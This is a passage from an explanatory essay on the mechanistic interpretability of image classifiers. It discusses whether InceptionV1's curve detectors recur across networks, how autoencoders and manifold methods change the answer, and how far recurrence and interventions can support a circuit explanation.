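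The two approaches would be easy to combine. Researchers could match neurons in mixed3b with those in a layer of VGG19 or ResNet50 by correlating their responses to ordinary photographs, then select the partners of the ten curve detectors regardless of their optimised images. They could then show arcs and angles to both sets and compare the tuning curves. If a partner responded to the clock photographs but not to a drawn arc, the high correlation would have been misleading. If the partners responded to arcs but at different angles from the originals, the networks would share the family of detectors but not its individual neurons.

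## Whether the recurring unit is a neuron, a direction or a continuous manifold

Matching neurons between networks assumes that the neuron is the unit that should recur. Since 2024, researchers have also described InceptionV1's curve detectors using two other units. One is a direction in a layer's activations, which combines several neurons. The other is a continuous manifold that covers every curve orientation, with each curve neuron corresponding to one angle on it.

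### New curve features in the gaps

The ten curve neurons in mixed3b leave gaps in the circle of orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton looked for combinations of neurons that fill them. She trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the first five layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. It approximates the layer's activations x at one image position as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i · d_i

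where d_i is a learned direction, f_i is how active that direction is, and b is a constant. As in sparse coding, training minimises the squared error plus a sparsity penalty, here λ Σ_i f_i‖d_i‖. For mixed3b she used eight times as many directions as neurons. She took ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with large activations, since most positions (in plain backgrounds, for example) produce very little.

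She then repeated the Circuits researchers' test with drawn arcs. Some of the learned features had nearly the same tuning as known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to orientations that no single neuron preferred.

The autoencoders also split some hard-to-describe neurons into separate features. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the Circuits researchers couldn't classify, split into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. Neuron 376 in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries but prefers fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature with the same orientation.

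### What happened to the double curves

Some neurons in mixed3b respond to curves at two very different orientations. If features are in superposition, such a neuron may represent two curve features at once. Gorton's autoencoder split one of these neurons, 3b:359, mainly into two single-curve features and another double-curve feature.

She suspected that the remaining double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty λ. As λ increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose.

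This fits her suspicion, but the penalty alone could produce the same trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a left-hand curve produces an activation of length 5, made up of a part of length 3 that it shares with the right-hand curve and a perpendicular part of length 4 that it doesn't share. The penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 if each part has its own direction, but 5 if one direction represents the whole activation. A larger λ therefore favours directions for single curves, even if the shared part is real and later layers use it.

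Gorton calls the study a very early report. She thinks her examples are representative but says she isn't trying to defend this claim systematically. Her autoencoder for mixed3b covered only the five-by-five branch. When she later trained autoencoders on the whole layer, even the features most concentrated in that branch had only about 80 per cent of their positive weights there, and some other features had almost none. Eighty per cent is still a high share for a branch with a fifth of the layer's neurons. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the single-branch autoencoder probably missed less of the curve family than of most others.

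### Two versions of InceptionV1

Gorton found that a widely used PyTorch copy of InceptionV1, provided by the feature visualisation library Lucent, did not behave like the TensorFlow original that the Circuits researchers had used. The conversion had slightly changed the local response normalisation, a step that scales down a neuron's response when other neurons at the same position are active. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that these small differences "significantly modify model behaviour", but does not give a figure. Gorton corrected her copy and submitted the fix to Lucent.

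The uncorrected version is a slightly different network with the same name. If a result about a curve neuron fails to replicate in it, the conversion may be the reason. Ruling that out would require running both versions on the same images.

### Features that turn with the image

An ordinary autoencoder doesn't represent the fact that two of its curve features are rotated copies of each other. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, built that relation into the training. She rotated each photograph to 16 angles, 22.5 degrees apart, and did the same with its mirror image, giving 32 versions. The model has to reconstruct the activations at the corresponding point in all 32 from the activations for the upright photograph alone.

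Each learned feature therefore comes with 32 vectors, one for each version of the image, and comparing them shows the feature's symmetry. If the vectors for 0 and 180 degrees match, the network represents the feature the same way after half a turn. The curve features in mixed3b matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched after 180 degrees. The paper illustrates this with only three features, but the result agrees with the drawn-curve tests, and the method doesn't require drawings.

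Gorton treated features as similar if any rotation or reflection aligned them. The features then formed clusters that largely matched the families the Circuits researchers had sorted by hand. Features from a standard autoencoder formed much fuzzier clusters. She also mentioned evidence that the curve features lie on a manifold, an idea that other researchers took up in 2026.

### One block for every orientation

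Fel and colleagues, a group that includes Nick Cammarata of the original curve studies, replaced single directions with blocks. A block is a small set of directions that switch on and off together. Their model approximates an activation as

x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g

where D_g contains the b directions of block g and z_g is a list of b coordinates. Only the k blocks with the longest z_g stay active, and all the others are set to zero. Within an active block the coordinates can take any values, positive or negative, at no further cost.

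The length of a block's z_g therefore shows how strongly a feature is present, and its coordinates show which version of the feature it is. An ordinary autoencoder stores only the strength for each direction, so it needs a separate direction for every range of orientations.

The researchers trained this model on InceptionV1 with blocks of 16 directions, far more than a circle needs, and showed the network drawn curves at every orientation. Individual neurons and autoencoder features each responded to a narrow wedge of orientations, but one block was active all the way round. To see how it stored the angle θ, they wrote its contribution to the activation as a sum of waves:

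m(θ) = m_0 + Σ_ω (p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ)

Here p_ω and q_ω are fixed vectors in the layer's activation space. Each value of ω gives a mode, or harmonic, that completes ω cycles as the curve rotates once. The first mode distinguishes all 360 degrees. The second has the same value for an arch and a bowl, so it distinguishes the tilt of a curve but not which way the curve bends. The third repeats every 120 degrees.

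The first three modes accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the block's variance. Sixteen directions can represent many modes, and a sum of waves can fit almost anything, so Fel and colleagues checked whether the second and third modes could be noise. They kept the first mode of the input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The last row of the table adds a calculation for a different alternative, explained below.

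| Share of variance | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's response, before the block | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First mode plus noise, through the block | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Separate detectors with Gaussian tuning | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

Noise clearly can't explain the higher modes. But a layer that contained nothing except separate curve detectors would have them too. Suppose each detector has a Gaussian tuning curve of the same height and of width σ, in radians. As a curve turns, their joint response traces a closed loop, and mode ω holds a share of the variance proportional to

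exp(−ω²σ²)

whatever the detectors' preferred orientations are. A width of 20 degrees, chosen to fit the first mode, gives the last row of the table, which is close to the network's actual response. Narrow tuning curves need several waves to describe them, and the Circuits researchers had already found that the curve neurons' tuning is roughly Gaussian.

The block's size doesn't settle the matter either, because the ten neurons in the original family span at most ten dimensions and would all fit inside a block of 16. The experiment shows that a single block can hold the whole curve family, but it is much weaker evidence that the network uses the manifold itself and that the neurons are fragments of it.

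The first mode also has a larger share in the block than in the network's own response. The block keeps only part of that response, and that part looks more like a simple circle than the whole does.

### Repeats, echoes and double curves as readings of one block

If a later unit takes a weighted sum of the block's coordinates, its tuning depends on which modes it uses. A unit that uses only the second mode has a response of the form cos 2(θ − p), which repeats every 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues propose that this explains why the Circuits researchers saw units in some families repeat after half a turn instead of a full one. They infer this from the symmetry of the second mode and report no measurements of those units.

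The same reasoning can describe echoes. The combination

cos θ + 2 cos 2θ

is 3 for a curve at the preferred orientation and 1 for its opposite, like an early curve detector that also responds weakly to bowls.

It can describe a double curve as well. The response

cos θ − cos 2θ

has two equal peaks, about 75 degrees to either side of zero, with a dip to zero between them. Described with single directions, a neuron like this is two curve features in superposition. Described with a block, it is one reading of one feature. Both descriptions predict the same responses to drawn curves, so responses to single curves can't show which of them is right for 3b:359.

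Images with two curves might be a better test. If the neuron combines two separate features, its response to an image containing both curves should be about the sum of its responses to each curve alone. The block model gives no fixed prediction, because each active manifold in it contributes one point, and two curves at the same position would need two.

### The same circle in two networks

Manifolds would change what it means for a feature to recur. Take the simplest case, in which a network stores the orientation a of a curve as the pair (cos a, sin a). A detector with preferred orientation p can read its response off this pair:

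cos(a − p) = cos p · cos a + sin p · sin a

Now suppose that network A has four such detectors, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and network B has four at 45, 135, 225 and 315. Both carry the whole circle. The values of B's first two detectors, r_45 and r_135, are enough to recover the original pair:

cos a = (r_45 − r_135)/√2

sin a = (r_45 + r_135)/√2

A later layer can compute the same things from orientation in either network. But the nearest detectors in A and B are 45 degrees apart. If all orientations are equally common, the correlation between two detectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which here is only 0.71, so each accounts for just half of the other's variance. After a ReLU the correlation drops to 0.59, but the circle is still intact because subtracting opposite detectors restores the negative values.

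Under one-to-one matching, these networks would appear only moderately similar. Under a method that allows rotations, they would appear identical before the ReLU, which would be correct in this case because a rotated curve detector is still a curve detector. But rotations are misleading when they mix a curve neuron with a texture neuron. A possible compromise is to use blocks, which would allow units to rotate within a feature but not between features.

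For real curve detectors, the loss from one-to-one matching may be fairly small. If each network had ten evenly spaced detectors with cosine tuning, each detector's nearest match in the other network would be at most 18 degrees away, and their correlation would be at least 0.95. InceptionV1's detectors are unevenly spaced and more narrowly tuned, so their matches could be worse.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the curve manifold recurs in other networks. Fel and colleagues looked for it only in InceptionV1. A second network would need a block that is active at all orientations. For a close match, the block's modes should also have shares of the variance similar to those in InceptionV1, since those shares determine how sharply the detectors can be tuned.

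### How superposition can hide shared features

The circle is one case of a more general problem. Two networks may represent the same features but distribute them over their neurons differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out the effect on neuron matching. If a neuron in one network represents a single feature and its best partner in the other mixes n independent features equally, the two correlate at

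1/√n

which is 0.58 for three features. If both networks mix features in pairs but choose different pairs, so that matched neurons have one feature in common, the correlation is 0.5.

The first test used small artificial networks trained to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks with different starting weights stored many of the same features, but almost no neuron's mixture of the shared features matched one in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. Comparing the features of sparse autoencoders, trained separately on each network, instead of neurons sharply raised the matching score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons. It lowered the score for those with 8, perhaps because they shared fewer features.

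Longon and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet50 and two of a vision transformer on ImageNet. In the transformer, autoencoder features matched better between copies than neurons did at both layers examined. In ResNet50, they matched better at a deep layer but worse at an intermediate one. The researchers suggest that individual neurons may already represent simpler features fairly cleanly, in which case the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits. The intermediate-layer result is the most relevant to curve detectors, which form in early layers, and it doesn't support the idea that superposition hides much of their recurrence.

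Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, extend the argument to scores for whole layers. They treat the responses of m neurons as a linear compression y = Az of n features, with n larger than m. Suppose two networks have identical features but independent random matrices A. Their score by centred kernel alignment (CKA) is then about

m/(m + n)

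With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, that is roughly 0.09. If the features are sparse enough, they can still be recovered from either network. In simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some features could score higher than more heavily compressed pairs with identical features.

The paper points out that random matrices are close to a worst case, since networks trained in similar ways may compress features in similar ways. It also tests pairs of pretrained vision models from the DINO and CLIP families. In most comparisons, one model's autoencoder features predicted the other model's activations better than its raw activations did. But the autoencoders were trained jointly, so that the code from one model had to reconstruct the activations of both, and this may account for some of the improvement. The test also covered only the class token, not the image patches in which researchers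 have found curve features.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that superposition might matter less for prominent features. Visual neurons such as complex cells and face-selective cells have similar tuning across individuals and species, which suggests that some features reliably have their own neurons. InceptionV1's curve features may be among them, because several autoencoder features closely match single curve neurons.

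### How much the method decides

Removing superposition helps a comparison only if the autoencoder finds features that the network actually uses. There is a good reason to doubt this for curves, and it comes from the circle again. Suppose an autoencoder may use only one direction at a time to describe a point on a circle of radius 1, and has n directions spaced evenly around it. A point halfway between two directions is 180/n degrees from either of them, which leaves an error of

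sin(180°/n)

The error is 0.71 for 4 directions, 0.31 for 10 and 0.16 for 20. Each added direction reduces the error, so a larger autoencoder tends to find more curve detectors, even though the network hasn't changed. Fel and colleagues make the same argument in general terms and conclude that the many curve features are an artefact of the autoencoder. If they are right, Gorton's new features show that orientations in the gaps can be read from the layer, but we can infer little about InceptionV1 from the number of features.

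The objection applies to blocks too, because a method designed to find them will describe a layer in blocks whether or not the network uses them as units. Fel and colleagues tested their models on artificial data made by adding up points from known manifolds. For each manifold, the blocks recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance, against about 53 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder. But those data had the structure that the block models assume. Better evidence comes from DINOv3, a vision transformer, where the average block used only two to four dimensions even when the researchers allowed it 16.

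Autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features, as Paulo and Belrose found in work cited by Liu and colleagues. If two networks appear to have different curve features, the difference may therefore come from their autoencoders. Longon and colleagues list this inconsistency as a limitation of their study, and they can't rule out that their autoencoders constructed new representations instead of separating existing ones. Their regression tests give some grounds for caution, because predicting one network's autoencoder features from the other's gave lower scores than predicting neurons from neurons in every case except one small artificial network.

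In the same work, however, autoencoder features predicted responses in the human visual cortex better than neurons did, by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer. The autoencoders were not trained on brain data. An arbitrary set of new units would be less likely to improve the predictions, though having more units to choose from could account for part of the gain.

A fair comparison between networks would need at least two autoencoders for each network. A difference between networks can count as real only if their autoencoders agree less than two trained on the same network do. Mahner and colleagues made this kind of check by repeating their factorisation on the same model.

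Neurons don't have this problem, because the ReLU acts on each one separately and so the network fixes which axes are neurons. To test whether a manifold has a similar standing, researchers could move the activity in mixed3b around the circle to an angle between two curve neurons, then check whether later units respond as they do to a drawn curve at that angle. Fel and colleagues have done something similar in SDXL, an image generator, where changing the coordinates of a pretzel block produced different pretzels, but they did not try it on InceptionV1's curves.

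## Whether recurrence supports a circuit explanation of InceptionV1

Suppose researchers agreed on whether the unit is a neuron, a direction or a manifold, and then found InceptionV1's curve detectors in every vision network they tried. It would be tempting to count this in favour of the Circuits thread's explanation, in which early curve detectors excite the later ones through arcs of positive weights. Written out, the reasoning runs:

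1. Curve detectors form in many networks trained separately.
2. Networks that share a feature build it with the same kind of wiring.
3. If a kind of wiring is common, it is what produces the response in InceptionV1.
4. Each further network is a separate piece of evidence.
5. So the circuit explanation of InceptionV1 is probably right.

The Circuits researchers didn't use findings in other networks to support their explanations of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for curve detectors, from optimised images to the hand-written circuit, all based on InceptionV1. They treat universality as a separate claim. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* starts with InceptionV1 and then concludes that its earlier findings "also hold across these different networks".

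The 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues displayed no weights from networks other than InceptionV1. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) nevertheless says they showed that the circuits behind these features are analogous in many image models.

### From a shared feature to this network's weights

Even a proof that two networks must learn the same features would leave their wiring open. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a result of this kind. They assume that each image depends on some hidden variables z, and that the probability of each label is

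p(label | z) = softmax(W* z)

where W* is a table of weights and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The rank of W* is the number of independent combinations of the variables that affect the labels. If a network has at least that many neurons in its last layer, it can classify as well as possible only if the part of the layer that the classifier reads is a linear function of z. Under stronger assumptions, including exactly as many neurons as variables, no negative responses and a preference for low activity, each neuron corresponds to one variable. Two networks that both reach this optimum have the same features, apart from order and scale. With too few neurons, the best solution is generally a distorted version of the variables.

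The proof applies to the layer that feeds the classifier, and curve detectors are in much earlier layers. It also treats everything between the pixels and that final layer as a single function, with no condition on how the network computes it, so two networks could compute the same features in different ways.

Finding the same kind of wiring in many networks also doesn't establish what the individual weights in one of them do. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they follow the same principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. Even if arcs of positive weights turned up in every other network, it would still be an open question how much InceptionV1's detectors depend on their arcs and how much on the thousands of smaller weights that nobody has explained.

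### Two factorisations of the same weights

The displayed weights can be the same even when the wiring differs, because each grid is the product of the weights into a bottleneck and the weights out of it. For example, if the displayed weights from an early curve unit and an early line unit to a later unit are 3 and 1, at least two different bottlenecks could have produced them.

| Bottleneck | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Later unit |
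|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | a | b | 3 × channel 1 + channel 2 |
| Mixed | a + b | a − b | 2 × channel 1 + channel 2 |

Without a ReLU, the mixed bottleneck gives 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b, exactly what the separate one gives. In one explanation, the network keeps curves and lines apart until the last step. In the other, it measures the total amount of contour and then corrects for how far curves outweigh lines. The responses of the early and late units can't favour either. There are infinitely many such pairs, since for weights U into the bottleneck, weights V out of it and any invertible matrix M

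(VM⁻¹)(MU) = VU

A ReLU on the channels removes most of this freedom. If a = 2 and b = 1, both bottlenecks still give 7. If a = 1 and b = 2, the separate one gives 5, but the mixed one gives 2 × 3 + 0 = 6, because its second channel would be negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Reordering the channels still doesn't change the output, and neither does doubling the weights into a channel and halving those out of it, but mixing channels generally does. The two bottlenecks differ only on some inputs, so they would seem identical to someone who tested them only on images where curves outweigh lines.

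Anyone can look up both sets of weights in InceptionV1 and see which bottleneck it has. But comparing displayed products between networks can mislead researchers, because two matching grids can come from different computations.

The factorisation of the high-low frequency weights has a similar freedom, because it requires only the channel factors to be non-negative. Take a fine-texture neuron with weights 2 on the left and −2 on the right, and a coarse-texture neuron with −2 and 2. The natural description puts each neuron in its own group. But the method could equally put the fine neuron in group one with a share of 1 and the coarse neuron in both, with a share of 0.5 in group one and 1 in group two. If group one has spatial weights (2, −2) and group two has (−3, 3), the coarse neuron's weights come out as

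0.5 × (2, −2) + 1 × (−3, 3) = (−2, 2)

which is exactly right. The fit is perfect in both cases, but group one is no longer a pure fine-texture group. The clean groups that the researchers found in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 may therefore owe something to which of several equally good solutions the procedure settles on. The weights themselves don't have this ambiguity, so they are the safer thing to compare.

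### Many explanations of one small network

Every weight of InceptionV1 is known, so the uncertainty is about which simplified description of the weights is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a correct description must be unique by applying the field's existing standards of proof to networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

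- They listed every part of the network that gives the right outputs when run alone, then every consistent way to label its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 in all.
- They started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate, they gave those neurons the state they would have for another input, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with both algorithms among them.

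XOR can be computed in different ways. "Either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

The researchers repeated the search on networks with different starting weights, sizes and target gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The first method's counts are too low, because the researchers tested only the sparser circuits. Every network that had a labelled circuit had more than one. This is a serious problem for any argument from recurrence, because the ambiguity recurred in these networks along with the explanation.

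The numbers don't apply directly to InceptionV1. Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only by a neuron that does nothing useful, and a network with spare capacity has room for more such neurons. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A classifier with 1,000 categories has to use each of its neurons for far more.

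Their one larger example is less reassuring. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then examined its last part separately. That part had only ten neurons, including its inputs and output, but 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't solve the problem in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

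Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so is enough. In the Circuits thread, Olah and colleagues made the stronger claim that one can read the algorithm off the weights.

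### Later results in larger networks

Most later work on this question concerns language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers varied the statistics of the input but kept the task the same, their search method found circuits with different components, but these circuits were functionally interchangeable. If that were typical, non-uniqueness would be fairly harmless, since the rival explanations would list different components for the same computation.

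*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for its own circuits. The study varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, each defensible, and found that the resulting circuits could not replace one another. The two results may conflict because the researchers varied different things, but the conflict means that nobody can assume rival circuits are equivalent without testing them.

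The number of alternative circuits also depends on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that a task can have several accurate circuits with few connections in common. The main idea is counting. Forty connections have about 1.1 trillion subsets. If the subsets' total contributions all lie between 0 and 100, and differences below 0.001 don't affect the decision, there are only about 100,000 distinguishable totals, so a great many subsets must share one. (These numbers are invented.)

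The argument is weaker for curve detectors than for a model's final answer. It relies on a margin that keeps small differences from changing the decision, but a curve detector's response is graded, and an explanation has to get the size of that response right for many orientations and radii. Each additional image that a circuit must match rules out more coincidences.

### An explanation that recurred and was still disputed

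Networks that multiply permutations provide the clearest test of recurrence as a criterion. A permutation of five items is one of 120 ways to reorder them. The network receives two permutations and must output the result of applying both.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, written ρ(a) and ρ(b), and multiplies the two. It then scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

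ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

which is largest when c is the correct answer. The evidence was detailed. In their main network, two patterns predicted by the theory accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores, and deleting the rest did not make the network's predictions worse. They found the same algorithm with other groups, other starting weights and other architectures. Which matrices a network used varied from run to run, so they concluded in favour of weak universality and against strong universality.

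*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up for permutations of five and six items and reported a different algorithm. In its account, the neurons track cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that move item 1 to position 5". Many neurons rule out possible answers, and the output layer combines their results.

Their simplest example is a neuron that tracks whether each permutation is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. The neuron receives +1 from an even first permutation and −1 from an odd one, and the reverse from the second. The sum is 2 if the first is even and the second odd, −2 in the opposite case, and 0 if they match. After the ReLU, the neuron responds only in the first case, where the product is always odd. A second neuron with opposite signs can respond when the first permutation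 is odd and the second even, which also gives an odd product.

Both algorithms had support from many training runs, so the number of runs gave no reason to prefer either. The useful evidence came from inside the networks, where Stander and colleagues found that the input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. The matrix account doesn't obviously predict this. The two accounts may overlap, since both draw on the structure of the same group, but Stander and colleagues present them as different algorithms and say that understanding why they diverged took extensive effort.

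In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) described a further circuit and used formal proofs to check their understanding of it. Unlike InceptionV1, the networks they studied have the advantages of a single hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely.

### The odds, with invented numbers

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states the general rule: observations that incompatible explanations both imply can't establish which one is true. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two rival explanations A and B and some evidence E,

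odds of A after E = odds of A before E × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

Let A be the thread's explanation, in which arcs of positive weights from early curve detectors produce the response. Let B be a rival explanation, in which the arcs exist in InceptionV1 but contribute little, and the response comes mainly from the many smaller weights. Suppose each starts with a probability of 0.50. All the probabilities below are invented.

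| Evidence | Probability under A | Probability under B | Ratio | A rises from 0.50 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors in every other network | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Matching wiring in one other network | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Matching wiring in three independent networks | 0.512 | 0.064 | 8 | 0.89 |
| The same three, matching only through a shared cause | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.67 |

If both explanations predict curve detectors in every classifier, finding them there favors neither. Matching wiring is better evidence for the circuit explanation, because the arcs of weights are more likely to form again if they make the later detectors respond to curves. The arcs could still form again if they don't, since early and late curve detectors respond to the same curves and training might connect them for that reason alone.

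Three networks count as three pieces of evidence only if each could have failed to match independently of the others. In the last row, the three either all match or all fail to match, so checking the second and third adds no evidence. Real networks are probably between these two cases. If a shared cause determined the outcome half of the time, the probabilities of three matches would be 0.656 and 0.232, and A would rise to 0.74. The networks in the thread share many things that could be such a cause, including convolution, the ImageNet photographs and the statistics that already explain much of the first layer.

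The strength of the evidence also depends on how researchers choose units. If they search a layer for units with the right optimised image and keep those whose weights look tidy, they are likely to find a match under either explanation. If the probability of a match is 0.9 under A and 0.7 under the other explanation, instead of 0.8 and 0.4, one match raises the probability of A from 0.50 to only 0.56. A match is stronger evidence when the search could have failed, but researchers then have to count failures as evidence too. In the original example, a network without matching wiring would lower the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.25.

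The gap between 0.8 and 0.4 also depends on the assumption that similarly trained networks tend to solve the problem in similar ways, which is close to the universality claim itself. The weights of ResNetV2-50 have no effect on InceptionV1, so someone who thought that each network finds its own solution would give the match the same probability under A and B, and would learn nothing about InceptionV1 from it.

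### What recurrence does support

Recurrence supports A much more strongly when the alternative is that the arcs in InceptionV1 are an accident of one training run. An accident is unlikely to happen again, so the probability of finding arcs in another network might be 0.05 under this alternative. With a probability of 0.8 under A, a single match raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.94. Recurrence is therefore good evidence that a pattern has a cause, which must be something the networks share.

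That cause could be the method of analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. If a method yields a circuit in a random network, it will also yield that circuit in every trained one, and the circuit will look universal.

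The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If B copies give scores and k of them are at least as good as the real network's, the estimated p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a language model. The classifiers beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A similar test of high-low frequency detectors could reach p = 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 randomised copies of the network, provided researchers used a fixed rule to choose the units to factorise.

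Recurrence also helps researchers decide where to look, which is its best use in the thread. If they know that three networks build high-low frequency detectors by placing fine-texture and coarse-texture units side by side, they can test whether a fourth does the same. The test can favour this wiring over one that refines earlier oriented detectors, because the two would have different weights.

Philosophers do not seem to have discussed recurrence across networks as a criterion for explanations. The closest debate is about explanatory virtues such as simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed into criteria for interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts such virtues as a prior, a judgement of how plausible an explanation is before anyone tests it on the network. It also allows the prior to include information from related studies, which is the nearest thing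 to a published argument for using recurrence. On this view, results from AlexNet could reasonably raise the prior probability of an explanation of InceptionV1 above 0.50, but they would not replace a test on InceptionV1.

A realist, who thinks that the network implements one particular algorithm, needs more than a favourable prior. According to the paper, they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Recurrence can provide such evidence only where the rival algorithms lead to different predictions about other networks.

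### Features that form only in InceptionV1

Recurrence doesn't seem necessary for a correct explanation. A network's peculiarities have causes in its weights too, so it should be possible to explain them even though they don't recur in other networks.

Olah and colleagues describe a circuit that probably doesn't recur exactly in other networks. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Another training run might well spread it over different neurons or produce a separate car detector. The account of which neurons carry the car feature in InceptionV1 could still be correct in every detail, and researchers could test it by editing the weights that connect them.

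The permutation networks are a more precise example of this. Chughtai and colleagues' main network used two particular kinds of matrix, and networks from other runs used different kinds. If the algorithm they propose is right, a full explanation of the main network has to name the two kinds it uses, and that part of the explanation is false for many of the other networks.

Slight evidence also suggests that networks keep individual traits when their overall structure converges. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained five small networks on handwritten digits until their last layers shared nearly the same geometry. They rotated each network's final classifier to fit the others' activations, and could still tell which network it came from in all 20 ordered pairs. The p-value was 0.0083, the smallest possible with five networks. The study is very small and didn't examine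 wiring, but it is a reason not to treat shared geometry as a full description of any one network.

Olah and colleagues compared a lack of universality to a world in which every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins. Biologists in that world could still study a cell correctly, but they would have to decide which species were worth the effort.

### Recurrence compared with interventions

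An experimenter can test explanations by changing something inside the network and comparing the result with what each one predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the simplest case in which this can tell explanations apart and observation can't. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Three explanations reproduce the output perfectly: that it depends on A, on B, or on both. The table shows what each predicts when X is 0 and the experimenter forces one unit to 1.

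| | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation with B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation with both | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both A and B holds up. Choosing the simplest explanation would have been wrong, and would have given no reason to prefer A alone over B alone. Recurrence would not have helped, because the explanation with A alone would reproduce the output in every one of a thousand networks of this design.

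The choice of intervention also matters. If X is 1 and the experimenter switches off only A, the output stays at 1 because B is still on, and switching off only B has the same result. Switching units off one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. A curve detector could be redundant in the same way, with the arcs and the smaller weights each sufficient to produce some response to a curve.

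A useful experiment on InceptionV1 would therefore remove the smaller weights from a curve detector, then restore them and remove the arcs instead, measuring the response to drawn curves each time. If A is the thread's explanation and B its rival, as in the earlier calculation, the response should mostly survive the removal of the smaller weights under A and mostly disappear under B. With invented probabilities of survival of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, seeing the response survive would raise the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.90, slightly more than finding matching wiring in three fully independent networks would. The hand-written network is a step towards this experiment, but building it did not involve changing the weights of a curve detector in InceptionV1.

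Interventions don't guarantee a unique explanation either. All 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR network had passed an intervention-based test. Adding more kinds of intervention can only shorten the list of explanations that fit exactly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations. Editing weights can also put a network into states that no photograph produces, where its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

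Researchers could run the same experiment on the curve detectors of ResNetV2-50. If removing the arcs abolished the response there too, the explanation would apply beyond InceptionV1. If it didn't, the explanation would not extend to ResNetV2-50, but the result for InceptionV1 would still hold.
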